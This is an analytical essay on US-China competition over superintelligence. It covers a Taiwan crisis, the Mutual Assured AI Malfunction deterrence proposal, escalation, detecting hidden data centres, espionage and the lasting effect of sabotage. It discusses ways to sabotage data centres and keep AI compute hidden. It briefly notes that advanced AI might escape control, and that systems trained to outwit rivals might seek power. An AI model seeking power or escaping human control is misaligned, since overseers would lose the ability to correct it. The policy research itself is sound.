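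### A crisis over Taiwan

A war between the United States and China would most likely start over Taiwan, a self-governing island that China claims and the United States arms. One company there, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) notes that AI chips are largely manufactured and packaged in Taiwan, and that moving the supply chains to the United States would take years. TSMC has begun making some advanced chips in Arizona, but for now the two countries would also be fighting over the supply of computing power.

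States find it especially hard to compromise over sources of power. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands from Finland that he seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a costly war. Powell finds that a concession makes war unavoidable only if it shifts the balance of power a long way in one step. Losing a few Finnish islands might not shift it that far, but losing Taiwan's chip factories could. China would gain less from the factories than the United States would lose, because they depend on foreign machines and engineers and might not survive an invasion.

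A blockade of Taiwan would let Beijing slow an American project without firing on American soil. The effect would be gradual, because data centres would keep running on the chips they already had. The chip shortage would hurt the United States badly if superintelligence were five years away, but if it were only six months away, a blockade would come too late to stop it and might convince Washington to hurry. Beijing would therefore have to act early, when it would be least sure that the danger was real, and would risk a severe economic crisis at home.

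If a war over Taiwan began for any reason, attacking data centres would become easier to contemplate. Fear of starting a war is much of what deters a state from sabotage in peacetime, and a war would already be under way. In the two-period example, reducing what the attacker loses by attacking from 0.5 to 0.1 is enough to change its decision. The risk would still be high, since an attack on the American mainland could turn a regional war into a nuclear one.

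In a crisis, each side might also have a reason to pre-empt the other, because its hackers could lose their way into the rival's data centres if the rival found them or disconnected its networks. In Fearon's model, no peaceful division is stable if the advantage of striking first is larger than the two sides' combined costs of war. If a state has a 70% chance of winning when it strikes first and a 40% chance when its rival does, the advantage is 0.3, which is larger than combined costs of 0.2 (0.1 for each side). Fearon doubts that leaders often face such an extreme case, and thinks that first-strike advantages usually make an existing dispute harder to settle.

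He is similarly cautious about 1914. He thinks fear of Russia's growth did not cause the war by itself, but made Berlin much more willing to risk one when a crisis came over Serbia. In the same way, a Chinese government that would never bomb a data centre merely to stop American research might still take a harder line in a dispute over Taiwan if it expected to be much weaker in five years.

The same logic gives the rising state a reason to make concessions while it is still vulnerable. In the two-period example, it would give up the entire first-period prize to avoid a war, because it expects to take almost everything later. By this reasoning, an American president who was confident that superintelligence was close should want to avoid a crisis over Taiwan and concede to Beijing on almost anything else. But he could not safely concede Taiwan while the American project still depended on chips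 from the island.

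## Deterring a rival by threatening to sabotage its AI

A state willing to attack a rival's AI project might be able to stop the project by threatening to attack it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) based Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) on this possibility. Under MAIM, any state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and this expectation may deter it from trying. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

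Threats against data centres had already been proposed as a way to enforce a treaty. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called in *Time* for an international moratorium on the most advanced AI. He wrote that participating countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", a line quoted by David Abecassis of MIRI. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect rivals to threaten sabotage even without a treaty.

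### Why MAIM might already be the default

Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM as both the situation the great powers are already in and a plan for managing it. A state would sabotage a rival's AI project because it fears that the rival will conquer it or build a superintelligence that nobody controls. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states have the means to do this, because most AI companies protect their secrets poorly and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a company needs to stay ahead.

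Some critics doubt that governments have the foresight to act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that spies and military hackers need little excuse, because watching a rival's technology and preparing to disrupt it is their ordinary work. This is a good reason to expect espionage and hidden footholds in each other's networks, but a weaker reason to expect attacks, because hackers who have broken into a data centre would probably still need their leaders' approval to wreck it.

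Abecassis asked in April 2025 why, apart from export controls, nobody had yet seen threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI. Some sabotage could already have happened and been mistaken for an accident. Or perhaps no project has come close enough to superintelligence to provoke anyone. In that case MAIM is a forecast about a later stage of the competition, and it is wrong to call it the "default" now.

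### The escalation ladder and the measures meant to steady it

The possible responses form an escalation ladder that runs from mild to severe. States begin by spying on each other's projects. They can then move to covert sabotage of a model's training, open cyberattacks, and physical attacks on data centres. The most severe step is to threaten things unrelated to AI. Delaney extends the list to nuclear weapons, and expects the severe steps to be much less likely than the mild ones.

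An escalation ladder gives the target several chances to back down. It also lets an attacker try mild measures first when it does not know whether they will work. Hendrycks and Khoja add that each step can show how alarmed the attacker is and how much further it is prepared to go.

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to discuss these steps beforehand, so that each side knows which projects the other would not tolerate. They also recommend that states build large data centres far from cities and leave their projects somewhat exposed, as the superpowers did with their cities under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. That treaty limited missile defences, which left each country open to the other's retaliation. It lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002 to build defences against states such as North Korea. Rivals can therefore accept vulnerability for a long time,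 but one may change its mind for reasons that have little to do with the other.

The last measure is transparency. States could verify where advanced chips are, and AI systems could help inspect data centres. A government has less reason to attack a rival's data centre if it can see that the centre is running customer-service chatbots.

Some of these measures have drawbacks. An attack on a remote data centre would kill fewer people, which might make a rival more willing to attack. Weak security lets a rival watch a project and use a cyberattack instead of a missile, but it also lets the rival steal the model. Delaney suggests security that is below the highest level but still keeps out ordinary criminals. A defender of MAIM, commenting online, argued that theft is a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two countries. That may reassure Beijing, but an American company is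 unlikely to spend billions of dollars on a model it has agreed to leave within reach of Chinese spies.

### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

Under MAD, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it threatens to stop a rival before the rival has the capability to attack. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, lists seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective and argues that MAIM lacks most of them.

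| Feature | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Clear trigger | Missiles in flight | None, since research advances gradually |
| Warning | Radar and satellites detect a launch | A project may be hidden or hard to judge |
| Known attacker | Usually obvious | Possibly untraceable |
| Ability to respond after being hit | Very likely | Unclear |
| Response that works | Near-certain devastation | Damage that the target may repair |
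| Weapons that stay under control | Warheads do nothing until someone launches them | Advanced AI might escape control |
| Shared understanding | Strong on both sides | Weak so far |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that two of these features do not matter for MAIM. A state does not need to survive an attack and then respond, because it acts before any attack comes. The target of sabotage does not need to know who is responsible, since the risk of losing its project can deter it either way. This second point holds for deterrence but much less for compellence. An anonymous saboteur can damage a project but cannot easily demand that the owner halt it, because the owner would not know whom to bargain with.

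A larger difference is what a state risks by waiting. Michael Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War. Peace then depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first. A country with missile submarines at sea can wait, because it will still be able to use them later. A country that relies on sabotage may wait too long, if its rival's AI becomes good enough to block the attack.

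Nuclear rivals also have a reason to hold back that states racing to AGI lack. In the model presented in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the prospect of a worse disaster does not make a state less willing to race, because holding back would not prevent the disaster. MAIM can be understood as an attempt to supply such a reason by making a state that races likely to lose its project.

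Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM is better compared to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme than to MAD. MAD has helped prevent nuclear war for most of a century, while MAIM only has to hold off the most dangerous projects for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify. Since they wrote this in September 2025, the United States has fought a second campaign against Iran, and inspectors still cannot check the enriched uranium. If Iran is the model, sabotage would have to be repeated, and the target, unlike Iran, would have nuclear weapons.

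### What Delaney's estimates imply

Delaney's estimates for the three premises of his forecast, 70%, 60% and 60%, multiply to about 25%. The table lists the premises in that order and shows how the product changes when only one estimate changes.

| Premise | If it falls to 30% | If it rises to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to be disempowered | 11% | 32% |
| China carries out effective sabotage | 13% | 38% |
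| The United States backs down | 13% | 38% |

Raising any one of Delaney's three probabilities to 100% would still leave their product below half, at 36% if it were the first and 42% if it were either of the others. Anyone who thinks MAIM will probably work therefore has to be more confident than Delaney about at least two of the premises.

Some of his arguments suggest what could change these estimates. He thinks influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. If they continue to doubt it, the first estimate should be lower. A war over Taiwan would raise the second estimate. The third would rise if China offered to limit its own AI in return, though whether a threatened state would yield is itself a large question.

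The same estimates give about a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China carries out effective sabotage and the United States refuses to back down. Effective sabotage would therefore lead to a confrontation between nuclear powers in two cases for every three in which it led to restraint.

The 25% may also be too low as an estimate of the chance that deterrence works. Delaney counts the second premise as true only if attacks delay American AI. If Washington slowed down after a warning, China would have no need to attack, and the premise would count as false even though the threat had succeeded. The product therefore omits the outcome that supporters of MAIM most want.

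### The missing red line

Abecassis argues that a red line has to meet three conditions. A state must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, its rival must be able to see when it crosses, and both must know where the line is. Hendrycks and colleagues would put the line at fully automated AI research, which they call an "intelligence recursion".

Abecassis thinks this line comes too late. If fully automated research could produce superintelligence within weeks, a rival would have almost no time to notice and respond. An earlier line, drawn where AI systems become capable of such research, would also cover much ordinary progress, because a model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too. Developers often cannot predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can make it more capable after training by giving it better tools.

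Delaney's worry that a state could approach the line in small steps may already be coming true. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that AI coding agents had become crucial to AI engineering and that this was arguably an early stage of an intelligence explosion, but nobody threatened an attack over this change.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give rivals months or years to respond to a recursion, and that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, but nobody has taken down the American power grid. Laws likewise use words such as "reasonable" without defining them exactly. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would be useless. They expect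 governments to clarify their thresholds through continuing talks or, if talks fail, by using mild sabotage to signal that a rival has gone too far.

The power grid is an imperfect comparison, because a government that shuts down another country's grid knows it has done something hostile, while one that lets a company automate a little more of its research may not realise it has done anything hostile. A vague line can keep a state well away from an act it recognises as aggressive, but it does less to stop ordinary commercial work that gradually becomes threatening.

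Inspections could make the line easier to see, and Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat but needs a believable threat to get the inspections. To get around this, it might have to threaten things that are not clearly connected with dangerous AI, which the other side would see as blackmail. He would prefer a much earlier line, such as at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Rivals could see such a line more easily, but they would also have to give up or delay many useful kinds of AI.

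The lack of a clear line is a bigger problem for the advice than for the forecast. A government that wants to avoid an attack cannot keep to a limit that nobody has explained to it, although a frightened rival can still attack without having announced one.

### Threats that a rival might not believe

A threat of sabotage deters a rival only if the rival believes the other state is able and willing to carry it out. It is hard to tell from public evidence whether a state could find and disable a rival's project. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the state making the threat may also be unwilling to act, because it can itself be deterred. In 2018 the first Trump administration declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and Chinese leaders might prefer some risk of American domination to nuclear retaliation. Delaney adds that China has issued many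 "final warnings" that came to nothing, so Washington might think it was bluffing.

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary published within days of the original paper, raised a different objection. A state loses its programme whether it halts the work itself or a rival sabotages it. If the two losses are about equal, the state may as well carry on and hope that the sabotage fails.

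Abecassis explains the problem using the standard distinction between deterrence by denial, which threatens to make an action fail, and deterrence by punishment, which threatens to make a state regret the action even if it succeeds. Threatening to sabotage a project is deterrence by denial, but he thinks sabotage would probably delay the project rather than guarantee its failure.

Suppose that the leading state values finishing superintelligence at 100 and must spend another 10 to get there, and that everyone gets 0 if it halts. If sabotage has a chance *s* of stopping the project for good, carrying on has an expected value of 100 × (1 − *s*) − 10, so the state halts only if *s* is above 90%. If its rival also promises to punish it for carrying on, with a loss of 50, the state halts once *s* is above 40%.

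| Value of finishing | Chance of success needed with sabotage alone | With an added punishment of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 94% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 99.4% |

If the prize is large, the threat of sabotage deters a state only if the sabotage is almost certain to work, and adding a moderate punishment hardly helps. Otherwise, a rival would have to threaten something much worse, which is more dangerous and harder to believe. The threat would be more effective if the state feared losing control of its AI, because finishing would be worth less to it. The threat would be less effective if the state feared that the rival would finish first, because halting would then be worth less than zero.

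Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can be useful even against a state that keeps racing despite them. It would have to spend money on protecting its data centres, which would slow its research, and it might choose safer methods if rivals tied their threats to the riskiest ones. If it continued despite milder attacks and refused to negotiate, its rivals would have proof of its hostile intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would continue whatever the consequences once it expected this response.

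This defends a weaker claim than the original, since a threat that only slows a state down has not deterred it. The idea that protecting a project reveals hostile intentions is also doubtful. A government that had heard threats to bomb its data centres would want to protect them whether it planned to use AI for world domination or for ordinary commercial purposes. Mazarr recommends dispersing and hardening American AI infrastructure as a way to keep the peace, but under MAIM, China might see those steps as evidence that it had to attack soon.

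Doubts about credibility mainly weaken the forecast that the leading state would be made to stop. If China is unwilling to attack, or if the United States does not believe it would, the leading state will not halt. Someone who wants MAIM could still treat these doubts as problems to fix.

### Escalation to nuclear war

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that as security improves, perhaps with many AI systems looking for flaws in a project's defences, the project could become very hard to sabotage covertly. A rival could then threaten it only with missiles. If the rival wrongly believed that a data centre was training the most advanced system yet, it might fire on the site and start a nuclear war.

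Some people involved might also not understand the rules. On the most dangerous day of the Cuban missile crisis, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and Kennedy remarked that there is always someone who "doesn't get the word". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum apply the phrase to AI. MAIM works only if leaders already believe that going too far will bring an attack, so a leader who never accepted this could provoke one without meaning to.

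Rehman and colleagues feared that each side would study the other's research with near-paranoid intensity, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A state might then attack too early because it had poor intelligence about its rival. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that observing a rival's AI progress reliably is harder than MAIM's supporters acknowledge.

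Hendrycks and Khoja accept that these dangers are real but deny that MAIM causes them. They argue that any race to superintelligence would frighten rivals, and that poor intelligence would make their reactions more dangerous even without a written strategy. Talks, inspections and agreed steps would at least make disorganised threats more predictable. They also deny that threatening sabotage is aggressive, because they see the state seeking total dominance as the aggressor and its rivals as defending themselves.

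The reply is persuasive if governments will be frightened anyway. Mazarr wrote in February 2026 that neither side seemed to think this way. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there, while most reports suggested that Chinese experts saw the competition as gradual. If so, a campaign to make both governments take MAIM seriously could create some of the fear it was meant to manage.

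Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could not decide whether deterrence or an unrestrained race carried the higher risk of nuclear war. The answer matters for choosing a policy. But a higher risk under deterrence would not by itself refute the forecast that rivals would try to stop a state nearing superintelligence, because states have often done things that made war more likely. The risk of escalation weakens the forecast only if leaders foresee it and hold back.

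### Whether the balance could last

Under MAD, neither superpower had a reason to attack first, because neither could expect to gain from an all-out nuclear exchange. Superintelligence may be much more tempting, because it could bring anything from extinction to enormous wealth and power, and a government might gamble on the better outcomes. If the possible gain were unlimited, even a tiny chance of it would outweigh any finite loss from sabotage.

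Assuming an unlimited prize makes the argument too strong, because it would also justify a rival in attacking at any cost. Governments do not behave as though any prize were infinite. The more realistic problem is that when the prize is very large, the threat of sabotage deters only if the sabotage is nearly certain to succeed, which nobody can guarantee.

The leading state would also have ways to escape the arrangement. Rehman and colleagues noted that if it could finish building superintelligence before its rival attacked, it could then prevent the attack, so the threat gives it a reason to hurry. Wildeford and Delaney wrote that it could instead protect its data centres, conceal its research progress and promise massive retaliation for any sabotage. They considered this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without good communication between the two countries. The online defender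 of MAIM agreed that a state could find these options attractive, but suggested that a rival might respond by threatening any project that tried to build a large underground data centre.

Technical progress would weaken the arrangement even if both sides wanted to keep it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that sabotage of large data centres can slow AI but not stop it permanently, because better methods and chips reduce the number of machines needed. If better methods halved the number of chips needed every six months, a project that needs 100,000 today would need about 6,000 in two years. It might then fit in a building that satellites would not identify.

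They are also unsure whether a long stand-off would make AI safer. Researchers would have more time to learn how to control advanced systems. But each government would want AI that could outwit and police its rival, and systems trained for that purpose might be more inclined to seek power.

War games suggest that mutual sabotage could settle into a stable pattern without stopping AI development. Abecassis reports that in two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other in secret. Both kept developing AI, but more slowly, and he had not seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even strikes stopped it. He acknowledges that the sample is small. Root's RAND model has a similar equilibrium, in which both countries suffer actual sabotage and neither stops.

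Hendrycks and Khoja do not claim that MAIM would be permanent. They think governments would not rush to accept inspections without a strong reason, which the threat of sabotage could provide. States reluctant to cooperate might then agree to limits that each side could check and enforce. Delaney also thinks the arrangement would depend on verification, because a state that cannot tell whether its rival is complying has a reason to break out first. MAIM would then succeed if it lasted long enough to produce an agreement, even if it would otherwise have broken down a few years later.

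### Alternatives proposed in 2026

Two of the three RAND critics have since developed alternatives. Mazarr calls his "Resilient Equilibrium". He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances, at different times in different fields, so that no single moment would let one country dominate the rest. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI, while watching each other closely and staying near the front of the field. They would also prepare their societies for AI-assisted terrorism and for accidents, which he thinks are more likely than a sudden loss of national power.

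Karl Mueller, another of the critics, co-wrote the AGI Rideout strategy with Frelinger. The resilience it recommends is also meant to discourage attacks. This approach is nearly the opposite of MAIM, which relies on each side's projects remaining easy to damage.

Greater resilience makes an attack less useful, but it could also alarm a rival that was counting on sabotage as a last resort. Both plans are therefore safest if no country is about to gain a decisive advantage. If one is, a rival would find that mild measures could no longer stop the leading state, and might turn to severe ones.

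*AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda published in July 2026, also recommends that the United States deter sabotage instead of accepting it. Washington would commit to specific responses, such as economic sanctions, if another state stole American models or attacked AI infrastructure. Officials would keep a detailed, largely secret plan and publish a short version that was deliberately less specific. Hendrycks and Khoja favour the same mixture of clarity and ambiguity, but they would use it to protect a rival's ability to interfere.

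There is still interest in attacking a rival's projects. In August, Stokes called for preparations to strike Chinese data centres. Two months later, Rendall and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's programme. They thought a state would be most likely to risk a nuclear war if it could plainly see that its rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion.

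## Secrecy, and whether a rival's project could be seen and stopped

The coercion argument's third premise is that rivals could see a superintelligence project in time and stop it. Large projects are easy to find, but it is much harder to judge how advanced they are or to stop them for long. An intelligence explosion might be hard to see from outside. A company's data centres would draw the same power and it would go on selling the same products, while its software improved at a rate that only its staff could measure.

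### What outsiders can count

Data centres produce a lot of heat, and their cooling equipment is the clearest sign of them in satellite images. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) worked out how this sign fades as a site gets smaller, measuring size in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip.

| Size in H100s | Power | What shows from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers that look odd on so small a building |
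| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Almost nothing, since it fits in a 12-metre container |

A program that searched satellite images for data centres found every site in its sample that drew more than 10 megawatts, but missed all four smaller ones.

Nobody could overlook the biggest projects. The largest known data centre has computing capacity equivalent to over a million H100s, more than 100 times the size at which satellites start to miss data centres. That margin would shrink if better methods let a project use fewer chips.

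Investigators can learn more from sales records about who owns the chips than about where they are. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to a company, but its search, which was limited to large sites, has identified the buildings for only 15%. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They can't rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, though they think the larger would be hard to hide.

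A secret project could also be detected through the people working on it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that intelligence agencies could use financial records to spot unusual hiring or chip rentals. A lack of publications can also be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb.

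### What stays inside the laboratory

None of this shows what the chips are being used for. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers in August 2025 that this is a critical weakness in MAIM, because a state has to know when to intervene. Chips and data centres are an unreliable guide to progress, which also depends on better algorithms, new model designs and ways of learning from less data. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

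Arnold describes two ways the United States could misjudge a Chinese project. It might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence, and sabotage it. Or it might miss a new model design and do nothing until too late. He adds that the United States alone has at least a dozen advanced AI laboratories, some with several sites, and that a breakthrough could come faster than an agency could confirm it. A government that knows this may attack on weak evidence, and its rival, expecting that, may want to attack first.

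Events since then have strengthened his case. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was moving. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR spent about 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewed its employees. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and that most of the speed-up probably came from using AI to do the research.

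METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up, so a foreign agency that only counted Anthropic's chips would have missed it. Testing the company's products would not have helped much either. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that there had been a single jump and no lasting change of pace. The evidence against that came from internal models. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

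METR remained uncertain even with inside access. It said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up was as low as 1.3 times or as high as three. As Anthropic gave it more detail, METR also changed its mind several times about what might slow further progress.

### Whether spies can fill the gap

Hendrycks and Khoja think governments can see more than Arnold says they can, because poor security at most laboratories lets a well-resourced state obtain their information.

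*America's Superintelligence Project*, a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, drew on interviews with more than 100 specialists and concluded that China had almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. One researcher described a running joke that his employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab". The report also suggested that Beijing might at times know more about OpenAI's latest work than Washington did, because American agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies. The claim of penetration rests heavily on anonymous interviews and dates from April 2025. But AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes formidable state hacking organisations, with upwards of 1,000 staff, which can break into a company's network while also recruiting its employees.

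Arnold thinks American spies have a harder job in China than Chinese spies have in the United States, because Chinese companies work closely with the state and counterintelligence officers there face few legal limits. Chinese companies do publish many of their models, which makes the Americans' job easier. This imbalance matters less for the coercion argument because the project most likely to frighten a rival is American, and so easier to watch. The premise that a rival's project can be seen would be weaker if China took the lead.

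However, espionage cannot reveal what nobody knows. If METR could not measure the speed-up precisely with Anthropic's help, a Chinese analyst with stolen copies of the same documents would probably do no better. The analyst would also have to decide which documents to trust. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, predicts that AI will make technical spying cheap but flood the world with noise and disinformation, so that human sources matter more. But recruiting a well-placed source can take years, which could be too slow if an intelligence explosion takes only months.

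Spying can also start the crisis it is meant to prevent. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and a summit in Paris collapsed two weeks later. The Soviet Union knew the plane was there to take photographs, but a company that finds a foreign hacker in its network can't easily tell whether the hacker is there to measure its progress, steal its model or wreck it.

### Hiding, revealing and bluffing

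The state in the lead has good reasons to hide its progress. A rival that doesn't know about a breakthrough can't copy it or attack in response to it. But the leading state may also want to reveal its strength to deter an attack, or to open its laboratories to show that it is far from superintelligence.

Anthropic's handling of the METR assessment shows how these aims conflict. The company gave METR access but kept the right to redact anything, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for moving faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. A government that wanted to reassure Beijing would face the same difficulty,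 because the best evidence of how close a laboratory is to an intelligence explosion may also help a rival start one.

A month later, a dispute over cryptography involved more dangerous knowledge. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic said they had each found weaknesses in cryptographic protocols and reported them to the US government. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency asked them to suspend such research. The companies appeared to be continuing it, and argued that a slowdown would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic uncover encryption weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased AI* reported that the companies had restricted access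 to the findings even internally, and were withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

Days earlier Anthropic had published several papers on another kind of cryptography, which it said had no practical consequences for today's security systems, according to ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026). This is a sensible way to handle dangerous research, but it skews the public record towards harmless results. A Chinese official who reads both announcements learns that unreleased American models can find flaws in widely used codes, but not which flaws or how serious they are, and could easily imagine something worse than the truth. If the report about the NSA is right, he also can't treat American secrecy as a single policy, because the agency and the companies wanted different things.

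A state may also lie. Arnold expects a state that fears sabotage to understate its progress, and thinks AI could help it do so convincingly. Before 2003, Saddam Hussein instead made Iraq seem stronger than it was. He had no stockpiles of banned weapons left, and after his capture he told his American interrogator that he had kept inspectors out so that Iran would not see how weak he was. The bluff also helped persuade the US government that he was hiding weapons.

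### What governments got wrong before

From 1939, American and British scientists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, and that fear drove the early Manhattan Project. In 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and Germany's work shrank to a modest research effort. The Allies had no firm proof of this until November 1944, when American investigators in Strasbourg found the papers of a leading German physicist. The Manhattan Project, which by then employed more than 100,000 people, continued anyway.

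The missile gap was a similar mistake in peacetime. After launching the first satellite in 1957, the Soviet Union boasted about its missiles, and some American analysts estimated that it would have hundreds of long-range ones by the early 1960s. Satellite photographs helped correct this, and by September 1961 American intelligence put the number of launchers at 10 to 25. The United States had meanwhile expanded its own missile programme.

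In both cases a government that overestimated its rival mainly responded by building faster, which is mild evidence against the coercion argument. Photographs also settled the question of the missile gap, because missiles on launch pads can be counted, but no photograph could have shown how fast Anthropic's research was going in October 2026.

Governments have also underestimated rivals' weapons programmes. On 20 September 1949 a CIA report gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, which the Soviet Union had tested three weeks earlier. From the 1970s the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme behind a civilian pharmaceutical organisation called Biopreparat, and Western governments did not grasp its scale until a senior scientist defected in 1989. Biopreparat is the closest of these cases to AI, because outsiders could see many of the buildings but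 misunderstood the work done in them.

The record with secret nuclear programmes looks better. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) counts four that the international community has uncovered since 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. But nobody knows how many stayed hidden. During the Gulf War, American planners knew of a minority of Iraq's nuclear sites, and inspectors learned the extent of the programme only afterwards.

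### Security that frightens and security that leaks

*America's Superintelligence Project* recommends that the United States impose strict security on its AI laboratories. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study on AI security, told AI Frontiers that a Manhattan Project for AI would need the highest of five security levels to protect it against a country such as China.

The better a project's security, the less it reassures a rival when its spies find nothing. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 20% chance that an American company is close to superintelligence, and that its spies would have an 80% chance of finding out if it were. If they report nothing, Beijing can lower its estimate to about 5%. If the company improves its security and cuts the spies' chance of finding out to 20%, the same silence lowers the estimate only to about 17%, even though the company's research hasn't changed.

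Weak security allows sabotage as well as theft. National security professionals told Gladstone that China might wait until an American laboratory was close to superintelligence, copy what it needed, quietly sabotage the laboratory and give the stolen work to Chinese companies to finish. China would then be using sabotage to overtake the United States, rather than to make it stop as in the coercion argument, and would have no reason to demand a halt.

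The change from weak to strong security may be the most dangerous period. Gladstone says that secure facilities take years to build, and Edouard Harris, one of its report's authors, told TIME in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that dozens of existing sites might prove impossible to upgrade. A rival would therefore see the new buildings going up well before they were finished, and would know roughly when it would lose its access. That would give it a reason to carry out any theft or sabotage it planned before then.

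A state could try to compromise by guarding its models while letting rivals count its chips. Counting chips would help show that the state had no enormous secret project, but it would not have revealed the speed-up at Anthropic.

### How long sabotage would last

Gladstone says that relatively cheap attacks could disable today's leading data centres for months. Such attacks might not stop a project, because the staff would still know how to build the system and copies of the model would survive elsewhere.

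Attackers have often had to strike a nuclear program more than once. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos wrecked the equipment at Vemork that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear research. Production resumed within months. The Allies ended the supply only after American bombers had raided the plant and saboteurs had sunk a ferry carrying the remaining stock, a year after the first attack. Around 2010 Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges. Iran replaced them and went on to enrich more uranium than before.

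AI computing power grows so quickly that losses might matter even less over time. Suppose a state's computing power normally doubles every year, and an attack destroys part of it but doesn't affect the supply of new chips. The table shows how far behind its original schedule the state would be.

| Time since the attack | If half was destroyed | If 90% was destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 40 months |
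| One year | 5 months | 10 months |
| Two years | 2 months | 4 months |

The delay shrinks because the chips that arrive in a single year equal everything the state had before the attack. In practice, the state would also need somewhere to put them, and new buildings and power connections could take longer than the chips. Cutting off the supply of chips would have a more lasting effect. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC is not the only bottleneck, since three firms make all the specialised memory and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state could block this supply. It could hardly do so in secret, though, and would harm its own economy and many uninvolved countries.

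Losing a data centre before a model exists delays its training. Once the model has been trained, an attack can only reduce the number of copies the state can run, and if the model is good at AI research, the remaining copies can help the state recover. Mazarr's warning that a state relying on sabotage may wait too long therefore applies even if the rival's AI cannot block an attack.

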